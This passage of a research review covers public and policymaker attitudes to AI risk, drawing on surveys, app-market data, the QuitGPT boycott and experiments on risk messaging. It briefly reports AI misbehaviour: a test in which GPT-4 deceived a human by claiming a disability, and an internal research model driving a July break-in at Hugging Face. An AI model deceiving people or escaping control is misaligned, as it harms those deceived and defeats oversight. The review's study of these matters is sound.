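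The participants were unusually experienced with generative AI. Li and colleagues recruited them on Prolific with an invitation that mentioned generative AI, and 93 percent used at least one such tool. Eighty-five percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey the paper cites. Meta, which develops AI, helped fund the study.

### Do people recognise a risk that nobody has named?

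A person can worry about privacy in general and still see little wrong with a particular product. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied this among 139 students and recent graduates, most of them in computer science or data science programmes at a private American university. Between November 2024 and February 2025, participants rated their concern about 12 named risks on a scale from 1 to 5. They also read descriptions of ten uses of AI, such as a hiring platform and a smart-home assistant, that didn't mention what might go wrong. They rated how risky each use was and how willing they were to adopt it.

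The named risks averaged 3.70 and the ten products averaged 2.98. Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a home assistant that learns its owner's habits scored only 3.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that students do not fully apply their knowledge of risks to real situations. They may be right, but a named risk has no benefits, whereas a home assistant is useful and some of the students may own one. Some of the products also match their risks only loosely. The product for social inequality was a learning platform that adapts to each student, and a student could reasonably doubt that it makes society less equal.

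Students were less willing to adopt the products they considered riskier. Drones that respond to threats automatically had the highest risk rating, 3.45, and the lowest willingness rating, 2.95. The learning platform scored 2.43 for risk and 3.86 for willingness. Across the ten products, the correlation between average risk rating and average willingness was about −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

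This correlation is across products rather than people. A drone differs from a learning platform in many ways, and students may have had little use for a drone however safe it was. Within the same survey, however, students of computer science and data science were both more concerned about the named risks and more willing to adopt the products than the 23 participants from other fields. Nobody in the study had to buy or give up anything, so it measures intentions at best.

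### What worried users write about

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied what people bring up when no researcher is questioning them. They used language models to categorize posts from 2023 to 2025 in two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They report collecting 2,428 posts, but their published categories add up to 1,185, and they base their percentages on that smaller number.

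About 39 percent of the posts on the two forums were about difficulty controlling one's own use of AI, including dependence, relapse and harm to mental health. One person had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Others felt a loss when an update changed how their virtual companion behaved. Another 12 percent of posts were about extinction, AI acting on its own or alignment, meaning whether AI pursues the goals people intend. One forum is for people who feel addicted to chatbots and the other is for people who think AI is dangerous, so these percentages depend on how many posts came from each forum and do not show how common either worry is among users.

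The examples better show where people's worries come from. The posts about dependence describe the writers' own lives, while fear of powerful AI came largely from what people had heard or read. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk, and another cited a test in which GPT-4 got a human to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a disability. A third reasoned from a system's apparent tendency to "catalog my weaknesses" and feared what a more powerful one would do with them.

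### Does using AI make people calmer?

In Li and colleagues' survey, people who used AI more also had a higher opinion of it. Most non-users viewed both its abilities and its impact negatively, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. Li and colleagues note that Tolsdorf and others had also found more trust and less perceived risk among frequent users. Only about 60 of the 960 participants were non-users, so the comparison with them is weak.

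Using AI may well reassure people, since most conversations with a chatbot end without trouble. But people who dislike AI are also less likely to start using it. One non-user objected that it was built on "the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". Age or occupation could also influence both use and opinion. A cross-sectional survey, which questions everyone once, would find the same link between use and opinion in each case, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

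It also misses people who have stopped. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series of briefs from a company that sells data on app use, estimates that half of light users of AI apps dropped out in a given month in spring 2026, but almost none of the heaviest users did. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, of whom 50 like it and 50 find it alarming, and 40 of the alarmed people leave. A survey of the remaining 60 would find that 83 percent like it, even though nobody became less alarmed by using it. Apptopia does not say why people leave. Boredom is probably a more common reason than alarm, but surveys of current users overstate satisfaction either way.

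An experiment could settle whether using AI changes how much people worry about it by giving AI tools to randomly chosen non-users and, some months later, comparing their worries with those of people who didn't get the tools. Surveying the same people several times would be less conclusive, but it would show whether their views changed before or after they began using AI. Either study would need to measure knowledge separately from use, because the Future of Life Institute's survey found more worry among people who knew more about AI's abilities, and people can become skilled with a chatbot without learning anything about how its developer tests it.

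### Why everyday use reveals little about loss of control

Users learn from experience about failures that are frequent and visible. Chatbots make factual mistakes often enough for most regular users to catch one, and anyone can check a doubtful answer. Some privacy problems are visible too. In two of Li and colleagues' stories, Waso gives out a real person's contact details and comments on how long it has been since the user's last trip, which the user had not mentioned recently. But users can't see the data collection behind such answers, which may be why so few participants brought it up.

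Loss of control is rarer and harder to see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a false answer in one conversation out of 50 and does something dangerous against its instructions in one out of 10 million. A person who has ten conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, would get about 73 false answers in a year but would have only a 0.04 percent chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour. A year without seeing it would be about as likely if the chatbot never behaved dangerously, so it is very weak evidence that the system is safe. Yet among 100 million people who used the chatbot that much, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day.

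Customers also have no access to some of the systems that cause the most concern. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of July's break-in was a research model that the company used only internally, with reduced safeguards, during a cybersecurity test. ChatGPT users could not have noticed the danger beforehand. People who let AI agents work in their own files and accounts may be more able to notice problems, since they can see when an agent does more than they asked. Li and colleagues' survey doesn't show whether they do, because its 12 kinds of failure did not include loss of control.

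### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

At the end of February 2026, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier because the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use of Claude, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Anthropic was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (The Daily Star, *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, worth $200 million according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). An online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

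Users reacted strongly at first. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, another seller of app data. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. US downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, and the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions grew by 28 percent on Friday and 25 percent on Saturday.

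The damage to OpenAI was smaller than these percentages suggest. Lee does not give the number of deletions, and a small number can easily quadruple. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but were only 2 percent below the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1 percent of its users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. Claude had already climbed roughly 100 places in the App Store between 28 January and 22 February, before the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

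Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily US users put the boycott in a longer perspective.

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | about 13% | |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | about 25% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | about 25% | about 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost 15 percentage points of market share in the six months before the boycott, an average of 2.5 a month. It then lost 3.3 points in March and 0.6 in April. The decline began before the boycott, which may have sped it up for a month. Apptopia's March brief identifies Google's Gemini, which benefits from its place in Android and Google Search, as the main winner of the earlier period. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* traces the decline back further, to January 2025, when ChatGPT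 had 69.1 percent of the US mobile market.

Claude's gains lasted, and its share reached about 17 percent by late spring. But 58.3 percent of its users also used ChatGPT in January, and that percentage had risen by May. Apptopia concluded in its June brief that Claude was not taking mobile consumers from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's downloads rose 8 percent in March, according to Apptopia's April brief. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, had found with colleagues that AI assistants tend to grow together after major launches. He told the university's Smith School (2026) that QuitGPT had also drawn attention to AI assistants in general.

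The anger itself faded faster. Deletions of ChatGPT were up 413 percent from a year earlier in March and 132 percent in April, according to Sensor Tower figures reported secondhand in AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*. TechRadar (2026) reports that Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91 to 2.66 percent in April. By early July, ChatGPT's share of daily US app users had risen for the first time in eleven months, though Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) attributes this to something other than growth.

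### Was it about safety?

App data cannot show why people switched. Some were surely protesting against the Trump administration, since the president had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Others objected to military AI or surveillance regardless of who was in power. Many may simply have seen Claude in the news, tried it and liked it. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting users import memory into Claude. Price probably doesn't explain a jump over one weekend, but product quality may well explain why people stayed.

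The boycott shows that some users will act on AI risks to other people, in this case surveillance and autonomous weapons. But these risks arise when AI does what a powerful customer wants, so a user could leave ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal without having any opinion on whether OpenAI can control its models.

The protesters also had a demand that OpenAI could easily meet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company should not have rushed the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

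### Did users react to the summer's break-ins?

July's break-in at Hugging Face is a more direct test, because it was a failure of control. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that the incident was costing OpenAI millions, but a company can lose money without losing customers to a safer competitor. In Apptopia's figures for July, Meta AI's share of daily US users rose from 15 to 18 percent, while the other apps were flat or down. Apptopia's September brief, published after Meta had disclosed its own break-in, put Meta AI second with 17.7 percent, behind ChatGPT and just ahead of Gemini. One would not expect this if many users were looking for the most careful developer.

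A small reaction could still have gone unnoticed, because the news broke too late to affect all of July and most chatbot apps lost users over the summer. Some of those users may have left because they were worried about AI, although growth had been slowing all year.

Users also had less basis for choosing between companies than in February, when one company had refused a demand and another had made a deal, so anyone who cared knew which app to delete. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to break-ins. A worried customer would have had to compare their testing procedures, which few people could do even with full information. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was not on sale, so leaving ChatGPT would not have protected users from it. Habit probably mattered too. Apptopia found that 86 percent of people used only one chatbot.

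### What do business customers demand?

A business can ask for more than an individual subscriber can. Before it signs a contract, it can require security tests, prompt notice of incidents or compensation. But a buyer may also want weaker safeguards. The Pentagon did, and Anthropic lost a large customer by refusing. The refusal also brought it new subscribers, and Axios considered the long-term effect on its business unclear.

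Apptopia notes that Claude has a far larger share of the business market than of consumer apps. Anthropic's reputation for caution may explain some of this, but so may Claude's performance, its price or how well it works with a company's other software. Tenders would provide better evidence, such as how many points a buyer awarded for safety and whether a cheaper or more capable product ever lost because of its safety score.

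Businesses, like individual customers, will mostly ask for protection for themselves. But a duty to report incidents could also benefit outsiders if it covered internal tests and the buyer was free to publish what it learned.

### Would people pay for a safer system?

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on plans for regulating AI found a preference for safety, but it didn't include prices, so its results can't be used to estimate how much people would pay for safety. A similar experiment with products that vary in price, quality and safety could measure this. Suppose a safety certificate adds 0.6 to a chatbot's appeal on the researchers' scale, and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.2. The average participant would then pay up to $3 a month for the certificate (0.6 / 0.2).

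How much customers would pay for a certified AI system would depend on what the certificate covered. Fewer medical errors benefit the person who pays, but a lower chance of catastrophe also benefits everyone who buys the cheaper product, so a customer could value it highly and still leave others to pay for it. People may also overstate in a questionnaire how much they would pay, and they would have to trust whoever issued the certificate.

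The app and subscription data contain no solid evidence that customers pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. Claude's new subscribers in February also got a capable chatbot and the satisfaction of supporting a company they agreed with, so their payments don't show how much they valued safety alone. Measuring that would require offering the same chatbot with and without independently verified precautions against catastrophe, at different prices.

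## Does telling people about the risks change what they think or do?

Warnings about AI raise people's concern a little, at least at first. There is much less evidence that they lead anyone to act, and in one large experiment the effect on opinion was no longer detectable about two months later. Randomised experiments can show whether information causes worry, which ordinary surveys can't. Researchers randomly choose who receives a message, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the message.

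### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The concern was that, because attention is limited, people who fear extinction would care less about biased software or misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editorial and argues against it.

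*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people from Prolific. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect how the groups reacted.

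The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The average would rise by about as much if one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't change. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of them would look significant even if none were true.

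The one hint of distraction came in May, when readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In June, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points (p = 0.45), which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. The June result is therefore compatible with a very small distraction, but not with one as large as May's. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

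The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that worries about existential risk and present harms normally go together. The February experiment fits that claim, since the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. But in June the rise was only 0.12 points and not significant after correction, so any spillover is probably small too.

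The June experiment partly repeated the other two, but no other team seems to have published a replication. The result also concerns individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that it leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can give every listed danger a high rating, but a small government office may have time to draft only one bill.

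### A message about jobs, and a real petition

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages about a more personal harm, job loss, and then gave people a way to act on it. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a statement by an invented politician, who said that AI and automation would create jobs, destroy them or do both, and promised policies to match. A control group read no statement. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly to continue, so they took in more of it than someone scrolling past an advertisement would.

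In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who wanted intervention did not favor one particular kind. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts.

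Participants could also support one of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on their willingness to sign, while the other two reduced it by about 3 points. A message can therefore make people want the government to do more without making them more willing to petition for it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but Battiston and colleagues registered the experiment in advance.

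About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent of the sample did, or one in 14 of those who had said they would. Part of the gap comes from the procedure, because the polling company allowed a link to the petitions only at the end of the survey, and participants had to go to another website and give their support publicly. However, most real political acts take at least that much effort.

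The signatures also split differently from what people had said they would do. In the control group, 17 percent had said they would sign the pessimistic petition and 16 percent the balanced one. On the website, 52 percent of signatures went to the balanced petition and 36 percent to the pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not link the signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed what people did. They calculate that 3 percent of the population would still be 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but a campaign would have to show everyone the petition to get that many.

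### Which messages do people say would move them?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) directly compared messages about several dangers. In October 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk.

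They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the message most likely (best) and the one least likely (worst) to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Because they had to choose, participants couldn't call every message important. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often. With invented numbers, a message seen 3,500 times and picked as best 1,050 times and as worst 700 times would score (1,050 − 700) / 3,500 = 0.1.

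Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second to last in most age and political groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores only show how the messages compare with each other. Participants had to pick a winner from every set of four, even if none of the messages would have got them to do anything, and the message that came last might still have moved some of them. Three messages are also few to represent a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled the mental health average down from about zero. A better or worse message about extinction could have had a similar effect on that theme's average, but extinction ranked low in so many groups that wording is unlikely to explain everything.

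The method also relies on people's predictions about themselves. Even if only one in 14 people follow through, the ranking would still be useful as long as that share were the same for every theme. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest it isn't. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about job loss might therefore lead someone to take an evening course rather than put pressure on a lawmaker.

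### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience before and after a talk, without a control group. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience questioned him for another 13 minutes.

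About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose further, from about 50 to about 70 percent, but participants chose from seven wide bands, so a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

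| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people. Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because they had the most to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have tended to say they had known little.

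So many more rises than falls are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the arguments may not have caused the rises. After an hour with a speaker, people may feel that they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. A comparison audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much people's answers change anyway. Forty of the 129 people who answered beforehand also did not answer afterwards. If their views had stayed the same, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and even 4.4 is too high if some of them left because the talk annoyed them.

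The numbers also don't apply to the public. The participants chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already around 50 percent at the start. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5 percent.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. In a pilot study by Wilson, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. But asking people whether their concern has grown strongly encourages them to say yes, so this figure doesn't show a larger effect than the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi measured.

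### Should campaigners talk about near harms or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with concerns about jobs, children and relationships, then steer the resulting pressure towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single agenda.

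Other campaigners warn the public directly about extinction. One group, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science programme SciShow that had 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The argument against leading with near-term harms is that public anger about teenagers' use of chatbots will lead only to rules on that issue. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that their own approach could stall at age restrictions or parental controls, which would calm the public without addressing the largest risks.

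The claim that people respond better to near harms has some support, mainly from the MaxDiff ranking and from polls in which far more people worry about jobs than about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation has less support. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and lose interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They also suggest that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with the message, though Hoes and Gilardi's readers did engage with it slightly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, respondents gave human extinction and the replacement of people as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. Extinction evidently matters to people when a pollster asks about it, but they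 rank it low when choosing what would get them to act or setting their priorities as voters.

The opposing claim, that focusing on near-term harms leads only to narrow rules, is partly wrong about what people will accept. In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal participants turned a dial to rate a script as they heard it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips. Conservatives liked these specific measures more than "more regulation" in general. The 86 percent who told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted an off switch must also include many who don't expect a disaster.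 Campaigners may not need to convince people of the largest risks to win their approval for rules against them.

People can approve of a policy without caring much about it, however, and lawmakers react mostly to what people are angry about. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention without directing it at any one policy. That leaves the choice to politicians, and age limits are easier to pass than limits on AI development. The effect of broader measures also depends on how lawmakers draft them. A state might react to a teenager's suicide by requiring companies to test, before release, how their chatbots answer suicidal users. That law would do nothing about an agent that breaks out of its test environment, and it would not have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A testing law addresses the largest risks only if it covers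 dangerous capabilities and unreleased models.

The objection is therefore a good reason for campaigners to name the rules they want, whichever harm they begin with, but a weaker reason to avoid talking about jobs or children. If existential warnings don't distract people from present harms, a campaign can mention both. Engagious found that a script worked best when it moved from present problems to a recent incident and then to possible catastrophes. None of these studies followed a campaign through to a law, so they can't show which strategy produces better laws.

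### How long do the effects last?

Hoes and Gilardi measured people's views in the same survey that showed them the headlines, and Kestin and Soares measured their participants' views the same evening. Battiston and colleagues went back to 2,991 of their participants in December 2024 and January 2025 and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference was about 5 points, so the follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points but could have missed one half that size.

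Much had also happened in between, including a US presidential election and the fall of the German government. Battiston and colleagues point to earlier research in which information had longer-lasting effects than priming, which only brings a subject to mind. Their statements were closer to priming because they were a politician's predictions and promises.

Persuasion can last longer on other subjects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A conversation can address a person's own reasons for believing something, which five headlines cannot. But a dialogue about AI risk might not work as well, because making someone care about an uncertain danger is different from talking them out of a false belief.

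### Do events move opinion more than messages?

Engagious happened to test its script both before and after the Hugging Face break-in. In late July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. As details of the break-in came out, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the incident. In the August groups, the new script had what the firm calls a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

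This evidence is suggestive at best, because Engagious does not report the number of participants, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film. Any of these changes could have helped.

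Internet searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk by leading AI scientists and executives, and through the international safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The figures are relative and volatile, and a search doesn't show what the person wanted to happen. Still, news of one death seems to have led more people to search for AI regulation than the warnings had. The rise in unprompted awareness after the summer of 2026 also fits the idea that events matter, though it may have had other causes.

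Most of the participants in Engagious's August groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in until the script described it, a month after it happened, so the event could not have changed their views before then. The script's description may have persuaded them more than the executives' warnings did because it was about something that had already happened.

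## How much do policymakers know about the risks?

Many policymakers feel unprepared to make decisions about AI, and most of those surveyed consider its risks serious. The surveys measure opinions and confidence rather than knowledge, so it is harder to tell how much policymakers know. The survey with the best sample dates from 2022 and 2023. The newest, from the summer of 2026, mostly covers people who already work on AI policy.

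### Local officials in the United States

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and spring 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys local officials for researchers, drew a random sample each time from places with more than 1,000 residents and collected 524 complete replies in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across both years, 52 percent of officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30 percent said they did. Most (57 percent) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

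The 52 percent figure measures confidence, so actual ignorance could be more or less common. A mayor who has read enough to see how complicated the subject is may call herself poorly informed, while a colleague who has read two newspaper articles may feel ready. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of the public, self-described experts often held the same views as people who did badly on a test of what AI can do.

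When asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, about a quarter of officials answered "I don't know" on international conflict and war between great powers, and about a fifth did on inequality and discrimination. "I don't know" may be the best-informed answer about great-power war, since nobody can predict how AI will affect its likelihood decades ahead.

ChatGPT came out between the two survey waves, and the share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. The 95 percent interval for the rise is about 12 to 24 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A change in party mix does not explain it either, because the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans, who are less likely to support regulation. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

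Officials do not seem to have changed their minds because they learned of new dangers. Their expectations about 17 specific effects of AI, such as more surveillance or fewer jobs, did not change significantly. Only their overall judgement became gloomier, with the share expecting AI's impact up to 2100 to be negative rising from 35 to 55 percent. This change is harder to interpret because Hatz and colleagues also used the question about overall impact in an experiment within the survey. Officials may have decided that AI was arriving sooner than they had thought, or noticed that other politicians were taking it up.

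The survey's 17 effects did not include loss of control or human extinction, so it didn't measure whether officials had heard of either. It also ended in June 2023, before AI agents could do hours of work on a computer without help. The figures are best used as a baseline. Local officials may have learned a lot since then, or they may be further behind because the systems changed faster than they could follow.

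### What can 129 state legislators tell us?

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report an online survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. Of those who answered, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

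The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the 65 percent, but it assumes that the respondents resemble a random sample of everyone invited. That is unlikely, because legislators who find AI interesting or alarming are more likely to open an email about it. Without that assumption, the replies alone barely narrow down the true figure. About 84 respondents wanted to start regulating. If everyone who ignored the email disagreed with them, the share among all legislators would be about 1 percent, and if everyone who ignored it agreed, the share would be over 99 percent. The true share is surely not at either extreme.

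Weighting can correct for differences that researchers can observe. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. Among the Democrats in the sample, 67 percent supported formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans, so correcting the party mix would raise overall support from about 47 to 51 percent. Researchers can't make the same correction for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the other 7,226 legislators were. The sample also included no legislators from Texas or from California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

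Because the sample was small and self-selected, the survey is poor evidence of how many legislators were worried, but it is more useful for comparing their answers. The parties were close on social and ethical risks in general, at 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. But 65 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. Selection alone could explain that gap only if the email had attracted very different kinds of people in the two parties. The survey is therefore fair evidence that the parties disagreed about particular risks even though they agreed about risks in general.

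The survey provides even less evidence about what legislators know. The questionnaire asked them how much they had heard about AI, but Jacobson and colleagues do not report the answers. It also introduced AI with examples such as spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis. A legislator who understood those systems well in 2022 could still know nothing about the risks of an AI agent with internet access.

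A newer poll had more success getting replies, though in only one state. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous survey in March 2026 that 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered. Most used AI in their legislative work. When asked who should regulate it, 20 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans were undecided. Some of them may not have known enough to answer, but how to divide powers between Washington and the states is a hard question even for people who know AI well.

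### British MPs and the arguments they expect to work

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a survey of 102 members of the British Parliament (MPs) that the polling company Yonder conducted in January 2026. Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications and politics, wrote the study as a guide for people who want Britain to use more AI. Its main lesson, that companies should test their arguments instead of trusting their instincts, also gives them a reason to hire Teneo.

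The MPs saw six arguments against increasing the use of AI and picked the one that they thought "would be most persuasive to MPs".

| Argument against more use of AI | Share of MPs |
|---|---|
| Fraud, abuse and hostile states | 31% |
| Unpredictable, possibly irreversible harm | 29% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% |
| Damage to the creative industries | 10% |
| Use of electricity and other resources | 8% |
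| Surveillance and bias | 5% |

Teneo groups the top two as "safety and security" and, after rounding, gives their total as 59 percent. That total counts someone who worries about scam phone calls the same as someone who worries about a catastrophe. Only the argument about unpredictable harm, that AI is developing faster than the rules meant to control it, comes close to loss of control. With so few MPs, the margin of error is roughly 8 points, so this argument was about as popular as the one on fraud.

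The question is about what would persuade other MPs, not what the respondent believes. An MP who dismisses the risk of irreversible harm could still choose that argument because he has seen it persuade colleagues. Another might be very worried but expect the rest of the House to care only about jobs. People can be franker about their colleagues than about themselves, and if MPs judge each other well, their answers may reveal something about opinion in Parliament. But the answers do not show that 59 percent of MPs are worried about safety, and they do not measure what MPs understand.

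Teneo also asked MPs which of six reassurances would be most persuasive. A third chose the claim that AI is likely to support more jobs than it replaces, and a quarter the promise that a human will remain involved in important decisions. Only 10 percent chose the fact that the government's AI Security Institute (which the question called by its old name, the AI Safety Institute) tests advanced models for risks. MPs may think that their colleagues have never heard of the institute, or know its work but don't find it reassuring enough.

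### Teneo's experiment on the public

In February 2026, the polling company FocalData surveyed 2,004 British adults for Teneo. Asked to choose AI's most important drawback from the same six arguments, 24 percent picked unpredictable harm, 22 percent fraud and abuse, and 15 percent job losses. Teneo concludes that political concern reflects public concern. The results of the two surveys are consistent, but members of the public gave their own views, while MPs judged their colleagues.

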